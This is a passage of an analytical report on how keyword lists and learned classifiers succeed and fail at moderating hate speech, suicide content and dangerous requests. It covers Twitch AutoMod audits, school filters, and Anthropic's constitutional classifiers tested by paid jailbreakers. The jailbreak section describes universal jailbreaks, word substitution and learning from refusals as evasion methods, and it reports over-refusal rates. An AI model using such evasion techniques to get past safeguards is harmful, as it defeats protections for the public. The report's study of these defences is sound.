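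People looking for help saw the box less often than people looking for a method. *Equal access to online information?* (Scherr, Haim and Arendt, 2018) found that in 2017 the box appeared for just over 90% of harmful searches in English, but for only about 55% of searches that suggested a wish to get better. In the other languages, the rates were less than half as high. *Investigating Google's suicide-prevention efforts in celebrity suicides using agent-based testing* (Arendt, Haim and Scherr, 2020) found that the box was far less likely to appear when a search included the name of a celebrity who had died by suicide. This is unfortunate because suicides tend to increase after news of a celebrity's suicide.

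Scherr, Arendt and Haim repeated the international test in March and April 2021 with about 1.6 million searches in 17 countries and 16 languages. *Algorithms without frontiers?* reports that Google showed the box more consistently than before and that the gaps between countries had narrowed. Searches in Spanish from the United States still brought up the box less often than searches in English. In Bahrain, South Africa and Sweden the box seemed not to work at all, even though Sweden had been among the 14 countries where Google first offered it.

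Showing the box more often would have little downside, but its benefit is less certain. Google reported 9% more calls to the US helpline after introducing the box, but this was a simple before-and-after comparison. Haim and colleagues also cite a study in which the box did not lead people to search more for suicide prevention.

### How lists and classifiers age

The researchers kept their search terms largely the same between 2017 and 2021, while Google changed its system. Drift is the opposite problem, where people change how they write but the filter stays the same.

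The faster people switch to words that aren't on a keyword list, the more of them the list misses. Suppose a list starts with 90% recall, and each month 2% of the people in crisis who still use a listed word switch to an unlisted one. After a year, recall is 71%. If 10% switch each month, it is 25%. A list for adults who write to a clinic might lose recall at something like the slower rate, while a list for 13-year-olds might lose it much faster.

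A classifier usually loses accuracy more slowly than a keyword list as new terms appear, because it also uses the words around an unfamiliar term. A message with "unalive" where the training examples had "kill" still looks much like those examples, especially to a model trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Its score might fall from 0.9 to 0.75, which is still above a threshold of 0.7. Another new expression might lower the score to 0.6, and the classifier would then miss the message. Anyone can check a list for a missing word by reading it, but finding the same gap in a classifier requires testing it on messages that contain the word.

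Once someone has noticed a new word, the main work in adding it to a filter list is checking how many harmless messages it would match. For a classifier, labelling alone takes 67 hours of clinicians' time if two of them each spend a minute on each of 2,000 messages. Someone then has to retrain the model, choose a new threshold, and check that the model still recognises the old expressions.

Finding the messages to label can be harder than labelling them. If staff only review what the classifier flags, they never see the messages it misses, and the retrained model will have the same gap. A keyword list helps here, even if the operator doesn't trust it as a filter, because staff can search for the new word and label the results. If the classifier is a large language model that follows a written policy, the operator can add a sentence explaining the word. This is almost as quick as adding a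 list entry, but the change still needs testing.

Researchers can measure how quickly a classifier becomes outdated by training it on messages up to a certain date and testing it on messages from each later month, using the same labelling rules throughout. Retraining a second copy every month shows how much each update helps. Researchers need to report recall and the false-positive rate separately, since precision also depends on prevalence. Testing existing models on the newest slang is easier, but it only shows how outdated they are at one moment, not how quickly they became so.

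### The slang of the youngest users

*Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports a test of this kind on the language of people born from 2010 onwards. Manisha Mehta, who was about to start ninth grade, collected 100 expressions with 24 of her friends. Many of these, such as "let him cook", can be friendly or cruel depending on the context. Mehta and Giunchiglia asked children, parents, professional moderators and four AI models what the expressions meant, whether the meaning changed with context, and whether they posed a safety risk. 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’* gives the scores.

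| Group | Basic meaning | Meaning in context | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Professional moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |

The models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3) did about as well as the parents. Adults often knew roughly what an expression meant but couldn't tell when it was an insult. A keyword list would have the same difficulty because the friendly and cruel uses contain the same words.

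Children helped choose the expressions, which makes their high scores less surprising. The percentages describe a set of difficult phrases and can't be read as the share of real bullying that a parent would notice, as 404 Media's article suggests. The test covered harassment and manipulation, so the results bear on suicide only indirectly. Much stronger models have since replaced the four tested, so those four models' scores are a poor guide to what chatbots understand at the end of 2026.

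A more lasting problem is that slang changes quickly. According to 404 Media, a model trained on today's slang could be out of date six months later. Mehta and Giunchiglia add that these children are reluctant to ask for help when adults don't understand their online world, so an adult who misses the slang may not hear about a child's problem any other way. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, recommends that systems that interpret young people's crisis messages be tested repeatedly on youth language and have clear rules for when to escalate.

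Newer models can still fail children who use no slang. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, wrote five messages in the voice of a child and sent them to six consumer chatbots in August 2026. In one, a child asking for help with homework mentions being hurt at home. The top level of the researchers' four-level scale required an open, non-leading question of the kind trained interviewers ask, and none of the 30 replies reached it. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child described a friend's abuse explicitly and asked how to keep it secret, but they did much worse when a child mentioned their own situation in passing.

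The test used only five invented messages, and the top level is a demanding standard. But the researchers also found a likely reason for the failures when they examined 174 categories from 17 classifiers, benchmarks and policies. Of the 144 categories with clear enough definitions, 104 described what a model says and 25 described what a user intends. Only 15 concerned the user's own situation, and none covered harm to the user by another person. OpenAI's self-harm category was the only one in a classifier already in use that concerned the user's own safety.

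A classifier trained on such categories could recognise every new word for being hurt and still have no label for a child who is being hurt. Adding the label would not be enough, because every classifier that Egal and Taskin examined produces a flag meant to block, filter or refuse. They argue that a chatbot would make things worse if it recognised a child's disclosure and then suppressed the message. Alerting a parent could also be dangerous, since the parent may be the one hurting the child.

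## Twitch's AutoMod and hate speech

A learned classifier may still depend on single words, as a keyword list does. Twitch, a live-streaming site, gives streamers a machine-learning filter called AutoMod for the text chat beside their videos. In tests for *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) found that AutoMod missed most hateful messages, especially those without slurs, and blocked most of the harmless test sentences that contained sensitive words.

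Streamers can set AutoMod to one of five levels, from no filtering to maximum filtering, for each of several kinds of content, including hatred based on race, disability or sexuality. They can also add their own blocked and permitted words, a feature that Petrocelli (2017) announced on Twitch's blog.

### How the audit worked

The researchers set up private streams so that nobody outside the team would see the messages. One program posted messages in the chat, a second recorded those that appeared, and a third recorded those AutoMod held back, along with the stated reason. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the team tested AutoMod on more than 107,000 comments from four existing datasets. The table shows the results with all the hate-speech filters set to maximum.

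| Dataset | Contents | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Messages people wrote to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written text in which hate is mostly implied | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets in which hate is implied | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

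AutoMod blocked hateful and harmless messages from the DynaHate dataset at the same rate, so a moderator could not use a flag to tell them apart.

The overall recall of 22% isn't an estimate for real Twitch chat, because two of the four datasets consist largely of implied hate. The 19% figure is more informative because it comes from real posts, and the researchers counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive.

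Few of these misses can be due to people evading AutoMod, because the social media posts came from other sites and weren't written for Twitch. The people who wrote them may have expressed prejudice through jokes and stereotypes, which don't require slurs.

### Hate without slurs and sensitive words without hate

Shukla and colleagues used a language model to check the hateful messages that AutoMod had let through, and it found no swear words in 89.8% of them. They then took 110 missed posts without slurs and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group, and AutoMod blocked all 110.

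This result is less conclusive than it looks. A slur makes a message more offensive, so a good filter should also become more likely to block it. In addition, some messages, most of them containing slurs, disappeared without reaching either recording program. The researchers suspect that Twitch runs a fixed blocklist before AutoMod, and that list may explain part of the 100%.

A test with harmless sentences is better evidence about the learned model. The researchers chose 20 sensitive words and phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o use them in educational or supportive sentences. One said that all LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at maximum, although Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when the intent is clearly empowering. A model that classified the sentences by their meaning would have allowed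 nearly all of them. However, these percentages don't show how often AutoMod blocks real supportive messages, because the researchers picked the words for their sensitivity.

On the Implicit Hate Corpus, moving AutoMod from the middle setting to maximum raised recall only from 6.31% to 6.42%. A streamer who made this change would have blocked more supportive messages while catching almost no more implied hate.

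The audit also tested whether AutoMod uses the surrounding conversation. AutoMod blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful posts whether the researchers sent them alone or mixed with 100 harmless ones. This is weak evidence that AutoMod ignores context, because unrelated posts wouldn't change a human moderator's decisions either.

### Why a learned model can act like a word list

Many classifiers learn from examples found by searching for offensive words. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. At least three people rated each of 24,802 tweets. Only 5% were judged hateful by a majority of their raters, so a filter that used the list would have had a precision of 5%. Another 76% were offensive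 but not hateful, and many of the rest were innocuous tweets with listed words such as "bird".

Davidson and colleagues then trained a classifier on the ratings. For hate speech, its precision was 44% and its recall 61%. It found about 760 of the roughly 1,240 hateful tweets, with about 960 false alarms. The word list had flagged all 1,240, but with more than 23,000 false alarms. The classifier would probably do somewhat worse on new tweets, because the researchers tested it on the same tweets they had trained it on. The training data also included no hateful tweets without a listed word.

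If most of the training messages that contain a certain word are hateful, a model can be right most of the time by reacting to the word alone. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found this imbalance in HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts. Annotators had labelled 85% of the sentences with certain neutral words for minority groups as hate speech, so a model that flagged all of them would be right 85% of the time but wrong about every harmless sentence. AutoMod may have learned from similar data, but the audit of AutoMod could only observe its decisions, not how Twitch trained it.

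Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services, which other companies can use on their own sites. The table compares ToxiGen, where hate is mostly implied, with HateXplain, where it is mostly explicit. Perspective is a service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary.

| Service | ToxiGen: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged |
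|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% | 7% | 20% | 44% |
| Google | 36% | 39% | 4% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 16% | 10% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 6% | 9% | 41% |
| Perspective | 75% | 1% | 21% | 42% |

The 33% for OpenAI is probably too low, since the accuracy reported beside it implies about 54%. All five services missed far less hate when it was explicit, but they also flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in that dataset. Changing the threshold would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

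The errors also depended on which group a message was about. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, of which only 200 were hateful. To isolate the effect of single words, the researchers replaced only the term for a majority group in a sentence with one for a minority. The word "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to push a harmless sentence from 0.5 past a threshold of 0.7. The services also tended to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latin American people, possibly because their training data contained too few examples of it.

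Blocking slurs can harm people in the targeted groups who have reclaimed the words and use them among themselves with pride or affection. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of queer slang, cites an earlier test of the classifier Detoxify on reclaimed slurs. Detoxify's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.25 for speech by members of the group and 0.59 for speech by outsiders. But in a sample that Hartmann and colleagues read, reclaimed slurs made up at most 10% of each service's false alarms. Neutral sentences that mentioned or described a group, which anyone can write, were more common.

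### Whether newer classifiers do better

Newer models can make better use of context, but the studies so far don't show that they have closed the gap. Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's guidelines to several general-purpose language models, which told hateful messages from harmless ones better than AutoMod did. AutoMod was therefore less accurate than existing technology allowed, although a filter for live chat also has to work very quickly.

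*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences and found that they often scored the same sentence very differently. Some of the sentences praised a group but used a slur to name it. The researchers' school, the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slur as harmful, while the other systems seemed to give more weight to the overall sentiment. Neither approach is clearly wrong, since many people would object to being called a slur even in a compliment.

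Results on ordinary posts are less encouraging. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets, sampled to represent a full day on Twitter in 2022, and only 0.29% were hateful. None of the classifiers they tested had both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. Offensive tweets that weren't hateful caused most of the false alarms, as they had for Davidson and colleagues' word list.

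The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Out of 100,000 tweets, moderators who read the 3,200 highest-scoring ones would find about 145 of the 290 hateful ones. Roughly one in 22 of the tweets they read would be hateful, compared with one in 345 if they picked tweets at random.

Reclaimed slurs remain especially difficult to moderate. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and moderation systems, along with Perspective, on 300 posts labelled by members of the targeted groups. The systems' agreement with these labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers designed it mainly for chatbot conversations.

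Telling a model that reclaimed language was allowed helped only somewhat. When Chance and Chang gave this rule to ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the model had mostly become more lenient.

Part of the disagreement comes from the human annotators. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) supplied the labels. Its annotators belonged to the targeted groups but agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance, so no classifier could match all of them. Chance and Chang tested fairly old language models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

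### From hate speech to distress

None of these studies tested messages about suicide, but classifiers that look for suicidal crises probably come to rely on single words in the same way. Crises are so rare in a random sample of messages that developers may search for words such as "suicide" to collect training examples. A classifier trained on those examples could learn to detect the word instead of the crisis. It might then miss someone who is giving away a pet and flag someone who is organising a suicide-prevention walk.

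An operator could check for this with a version of the Twitch tests. Staff would add an explicit word to indirect crisis messages the classifier had missed, and use the same word in clearly harmless messages. If the classifier flagged nearly all the messages in both groups, it would be working much like a word list.

AutoMod's error rates on hate speech don't apply to filters meant for vulnerable users. People who post hate often know that slurs can get them banned, so they have a reason to avoid the obvious words, while many people in distress don't.

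In a crisis message, the writer is also the person at risk. If a filter misses the message, the writer goes without help, whereas a missed hateful message hurts the people who read it. Removing a hateful message protects those readers, but removing a crisis message wouldn't help its writer. Ranking is therefore less satisfactory for crises. A platform that removes half of its hateful posts has done some good, but a clinic that reads only the highest-scoring messages could leave half of the people in crisis without a reply.

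Davidson and colleagues recommend a short, precise word list over a longer one with higher recall. This makes sense when a match could wrongly label someone a hate speaker. For crises, the longer list is suitable if a match triggers a helpline banner, but the shorter one is better if it triggers a call to the police.

Filters for hate speech and for suicide content can both harm the people they are meant to protect by blocking too much. A filter that reacts to single words may silence a gay man who uses a reclaimed slur or a woman who writes about surviving a suicide attempt, just as school filters can block health information.

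Chance and Chang expect similar failures with other language whose meaning depends on the speaker. A moderation system often can't tell from a post whether its author belongs to the group a slur refers to. A chatbot that receives an ambiguous message about suicide can ask the writer what they meant, but only if the filter lets the conversation continue.

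## Classifiers tested by paid attackers

The hateful posts in the Twitch audit mostly came from people who weren't trying to evade AutoMod. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have offered people money to beat their chatbots' classifiers. The testers try to make a chatbot give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They know a filter exists and the money gives them a reason to keep trying, so their results show how a learned classifier performs when every user wants to evade it.

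*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Anthropic built to withstand such attacks, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. Both papers concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of writing to a chatbot that get past its safeguards on most questions in a subject. Anthropic worries about these most because a person without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon.

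### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's researchers begin with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the chatbot may and may not discuss. In their published example on chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and common medications. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each topic. The researchers have models reword and translate these examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. They then train a smaller or similar-sized language model on these examples, along with harmless material collected from contractors.

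Each example comes with its label, because the researchers know which rule it was meant to illustrate. They don't have to search for examples by keyword, as Davidson and colleagues did for hate speech. They can also respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating more examples. But the classifier learns only from the kinds of message a model can generate, and this weakness may matter more for teenagers' slang than for chemistry.

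Sharma and colleagues found that including examples based on the rules about harmless topics improved the classifiers' ability to stop attacks by over 40%. These examples help because a classifier that confuses harmless and harmful questions needs a high threshold to avoid refusing ordinary users, and then it misses more attacks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier that anyone can download, applies the same idea more widely. Its developers name self-harm as a topic with both harmful and legitimate uses, and write rules for both.

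### Where the classifiers sit

In the 2025 system, an input classifier reads the user's message, and an output classifier scores the chatbot's reply as it appears and stops it if the score passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their testers' prompts to see how much each classifier contributed. About 14% of the prompts succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both reduced it to 0.5%.

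In later testing, some replies looked harmless alone and were dangerous only in combination with the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It needed more computation, so they added a first stage that needs less. In the final version, this first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the chatbot already produces internally while it writes. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a full classifier.

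### What the attackers achieved

In Anthropic's first test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months (the researchers' best estimate is 4,720 hours, or about 26 each) trying to get answers to ten questions. The top reward was $15,000. Nobody found a method that produced answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

Still, more than 30 of the 85 reports the researchers analysed contained an answer to the easiest question at that level of detail. The prototype was also far too strict for public use, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

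An improved version refused much less. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, machine-generated attacks succeeded against Claude 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They increased the computation required by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a chatbot protected in this way. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. More than 339 people probably tried, because the post's chart gives 339 as the number who passed the first question.

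Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs using paid testers. In the table, a bypass is serious if a single method got answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Bypasses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
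| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final design did best, with one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours of testing, but one bypass is too few to show a clear lead over the others. At the oldest design's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 serious bypasses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together give better evidence of progress, with eight serious bypasses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest design's rate. This comparison is still rough, because Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests. Experts working outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed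 automated tools and a lot of effort.

The improvement for ordinary users is smaller than the 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports. That figure compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the small 2025 sample. Cunningham and colleagues' own rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, and compared with that rate, the drop is just under a third. The reduction in extra computing is much clearer, from 23.7% to roughly 1%.

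### Why a word list would fail here

A word list could replace the probe as a first stage that takes little compute, and one telehealth company uses a list this way. But the later stage checks only what the first stage passes on, so the system can't catch anything the list misses. That may be acceptable for patients who write plainly. A paid attacker would keep changing the wording until no listed word remained, and each refusal would help reveal which words were on the list. Anthropic reports that substitute words were among the most successful methods in its public test, even though the filters there were learned classifiers.

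A longer keyword list would block a lot of legitimate science. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher and a weapons maker may use many of the same words.

Learned classifiers have trouble with this too. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of questions redirected by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Operators can't improve a word list in a comparable way, because they can only add or remove words that both groups need.

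### Why fixed test sets overstate recall

A fixed test set measures each attack once, but a person whose message is blocked can try again and use the refusal to decide what to change. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of first attempts. The table shows the chance that a person gets through at least once, first if every attempt has a 1% chance of success, and then if that chance rises by one percentage point after each refusal.

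| Attempts | Person repeats without learning | Person learns from refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 43% |
| 20 | 18% | 90% |

With these invented numbers, a fixed test would show 99% recall in both cases. How quickly real attackers learn depends on the filter and on how much they can infer from its refusals.

Anthropic's 4.4% figure has this limitation because nobody revised an attack after it failed, although the test did include new kinds of attack, some of them aimed at classifiers. The researchers also chose the classifiers' thresholds partly by how many attacks in their own dataset each threshold would catch, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should. Sharma and colleagues give a similar warning about replaying old prompts against their improved classifiers, since the testers had written those prompts to beat a different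 system. Cunningham and colleagues add that a developer who relies only on artificial tests may end up with a classifier fitted too closely to those tests.

The companies therefore keep paying for new attacks. Anthropic runs a continuing programme for its deployed classifiers. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak on biology to $50,000.

Tests with people have their own biases. Participants in Anthropic's public test could check at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, although in normal use it could have fixed a weakness once it noticed one. Both conditions helped the attackers. However, counting only universal jailbreaks leaves out many smaller successes. None of these tests directly measures the share of harmful requests from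 real evaders that would get through.

### Repeated attempts as a sign of evasion

Retrying helps an evader, but it also produces a record of blocked messages. Sharma and colleagues counted participants as active once they had sent at least 15 messages and been blocked three times. Cunningham and colleagues counted only testers who had more than 5% of their messages refused, a threshold 100 times the final design's refusal rate for ordinary traffic. Anthropic suggests that in normal use it could look more closely at users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers.

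Whether this is fair depends on what a person usually writes about. The next table applies the rule of three blocks in 15 messages to innocent users. It uses error rates from the 2025 classifiers and assumes that errors are independent.

| What the user writes about | Messages blocked by mistake | Chance of three or more blocks in 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary topics | 0.38% | 0.002% |
| Everyday chemistry | 3.4% | 1% |
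| Advanced chemistry problems | 26% | 79% |

The rule would almost never flag an ordinary user, but most people who asked 15 advanced chemistry questions would look like attackers. Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers after checking their organisations by hand, which is practical for laboratories but not for everyone who might write about suicide.

A crisis filter that refuses to answer could create the same pattern. Someone who has written about wanting to die may try again in different words because they still need a reply. The operator's records would show a block, a reworded message and perhaps another block, as they would for a paid tester. Some people in distress also get past safeguards, as Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI, allegedly did with ChatGPT. An operator can reasonably investigate or suspend an account after repeated attempts on a weapons filter,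 but suspending an account after repeated messages about suicide could cut off a person who is still trying to talk.

### How far the results apply to people in distress

The paid testers seem to have worked far harder than most of the ordinary users in the earlier cases. Participants in the public test averaged about 11 hours and almost 900 chats each, and the one serious bypass of the final design took 30 hours to find. On Instagram, a small misspelling was enough to get past a blocked search. Part of this difference comes from the filters, since anyone can evade a weak one with little effort. Neither of Anthropic's papers measures how often ordinary users reword a message after a refusal.

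A filter that takes an expert 30 hours to beat may not protect a person in crisis. The testers needed one method that worked on many questions, whereas a person in crisis who wants harmful information may need only one answer. Sharma and colleagues point out that testers earned money for answers with half the usual detail and might have found stronger attacks if they had had more to gain. A suicidal person has different motives and might give up after one refusal or keep trying all night, and a test with cash prizes can't show which is more common.

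Even for weapons, paid testers are an imperfect substitute for the people Anthropic worries about. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 the company said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development. Trained scientists can ask for dangerous help during what looks like ordinary research, without a conventional jailbreak.

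The subject matter limits the comparison further. Anthropic's example rules on chemical weapons refer to an international treaty's lists of chemicals, which give developers a fairly firm boundary to teach the classifier. There is no such list for distress, and even clinicians often disagreed when rating ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. A message can also show that someone is in danger without asking for any dangerous information.

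If a crisis classifier could combine 90% recall with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about 47% of its flags would be correct at OpenAI's estimated prevalence, compared with 8% for the classifier in the earlier example. Matching the weapons classifiers' low error rate would be difficult, because ordinary conversations contain far more sadness, exaggeration and dark humour than questions about restricted chemicals.

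## Filters and monitoring in schools and libraries

Most American students have no choice about using filtered internet, unlike Anthropic's testers, who volunteered to face a filter. The Children's Internet Protection Act, passed in 2000, requires schools and libraries that take certain federal internet subsidies to keep children from seeing obscene images online. Many schools also use monitoring software, which scans what students write and alerts staff to signs of self-harm or violence. Web filters sometimes block pages that a distressed student is looking for, and monitoring may give that student a reason to write somewhere unmonitored.

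### Health pages blocked by pornography filters

Richardson, Resnick and colleagues simulated a teenager searching for health information in their 2002 paper, *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* They ran 24 searches on health topics and six for pornography, sorted the results by content, and added a list of popular health sites for teenagers. They tested seven filtering products, six of them common in schools and libraries, at up to three settings. *See No Evil*, the Communication Initiative's summary of the research, reports that the test covered 3,053 health sites and 516 pornography sites.

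| Setting | What the filter should block | Health sites blocked | Pornography blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | Pornography only | 1.4% | 87% |
| Intermediate | Also nudity, drugs, hate material and similar topics | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | Anything a school or library might plausibly block, such as tobacco, swimsuits and dating | 24% | 91% |

Moving from the least to the most restrictive setting would block about 690 more of the health sites and 21 more of the pornographic ones, or 33 health sites for each extra pornographic site. Most of those health sites would be blocked in the step from the intermediate setting to the strictest. That step would block more than 100 health sites for each extra pornographic site, although rounding makes this figure very rough, compared with about seven in the step from the least restrictive setting to the intermediate one. The ratios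 also depend on the test's mix of sites, which had six times as many health sites as pornographic ones.

The filters blocked sexual health sites the most. Even at the least restrictive setting, they blocked about 10% of the health sites found by searching for terms such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". At the intermediate setting, they blocked between 20% and 27%, according to PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002). At the strictest setting, they blocked half of the sites about safe sex. The blocked material included government pages on sexually transmitted diseases and birth control failure rates, according to Women's eNews' *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information* (2002).

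Schwartz (2002), in *Internet Filters Block Many Useful Sites, Study Finds*, reported that researchers asked 20 school districts and library systems how they had set their filters. Only one of the school systems had chosen the least restrictive level, which did the least harm.

### How these filters used words

The products relied largely on lists of web addresses, so these results are not a direct test of keyword filters. The researchers typed "condoms" into a search engine, but it was not necessarily a word that any filter looked for.

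Burt (2000), in *Written Testimony of David Burt*, explained the method to a government commission on behalf of N2H2, a company whose filter was later among those tested. The first commercial filters, in 1994, blocked pages that contained words such as "sex", and they had trouble telling pornography from a news story about the pornography business. By 2000, N2H2 and its largest competitors used suspicious words and phrases mainly to find candidate pages through automated web searches, and human reviewers sorted those pages into categories. N2H2's reviewers checked about 75,000 addresses a week, at roughly two minutes each, and added about one in four to the company's lists. If the reviewers were usually right, the automated search had a precision of about 25%.

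An administrator then chose which categories to block. Some products had a category for sex education, so a school that selected it blocked those pages on purpose. Much of the 24% blocked at the strictest setting therefore resulted from decisions about categories rather than errors in interpreting words.

The least restrictive setting gives better evidence of mistakes, because it was supposed to block only pornography. At that setting, the filters blocked about 10% of health results for some sexual terms, compared with 1.4% of health sites overall. The words on the pages may have contributed, since they determined which pages reached a hurried reviewer, but the study doesn't separate the programs' errors from the reviewers'. It shows that pages about sex are easy to misclassify even when people check them, but it doesn't give an error rate for a keyword filter.

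A filter that acted on words alone would probably have done worse. In Burt's earlier review of 14 products, most blocked none of 75 harmless sites on subjects such as breast cancer and gay rights. Most of those that blocked some relied on what he called artificial intelligence, a term he also used for word matching. Burt favoured filters and chose the sites himself, so this is weak evidence.

### What school filters block today

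Categories still cause much of the over-blocking. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) draws on records from 16 school districts in 11 states. In the Rockwood district in Missouri, the filter blocked middle-school students from the sites of the Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention for young LGBTQ people, and It Gets Better, which supports them. It allowed the site of Focus on the Family, a Christian group that publishes anti-LGBTQ material. The filter's "human sexuality" category included support sites and LGBTQ news, and the records show nearly 50 sites blocked under it, none of which hosted pornographic images.

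Thirteen of the school districts in The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) gave the categories of the sites they blocked, and eight of these blocked sites labelled "sex education" or "abortion". The sample isn't typical, because the reporters began with districts that had banned the most library books. The records also don't separate students from staff and visitors, who often get different filter settings.

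In mid-2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit that campaigns for digital rights, surveyed 1,316 high-school students and 1,006 teachers across the United States. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) reports that about 70% of students and teachers in schools with filters said the software had blocked something students needed for an assignment. Of all the teachers surveyed, 28% said their school blocked LGBTQ-related content.

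When a student types the name of a suicide-prevention charity into a school laptop, the filter catches the request because the student isn't trying to evade it and uses plain words. An administrator can unblock the site in minutes, but somebody has to ask. Ten of the 16 districts had no way for students to appeal. Even where students can appeal, a 13-year-old may not want to ask an adult to unblock a page about suicide or being gay.

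Burt argued in 2000 that critics couldn't name a single teenager whose health had suffered because of a filter. Such harm would be very hard to document, because a student who gives up on finding a page leaves little record beyond a log entry. Some students The Markup interviewed switched to their phones. Students whose only computer belongs to the school have fewer alternatives, and Richardson pointed out that people without internet access at home also tend to be at higher risk of some of the medical problems they might look up.

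Blocking so much ordinary material also gives students practice at getting around filters. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 62% of students said they had used workarounds. Many presumably wanted homework material, games or social media, but a student who learns a workaround to research an essay can also use it to reach other blocked material.

### How monitoring software reads students' writing

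Monitoring software usually leaves the text alone and sends an alert to an adult. Gaggle, one of the best-known products, covers about 6 million students in some 1,500 districts. Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, explain how it works:

1. A machine-learning algorithm scans what students write or search for on a school device, or on their own device when they log into a school account, at any hour.
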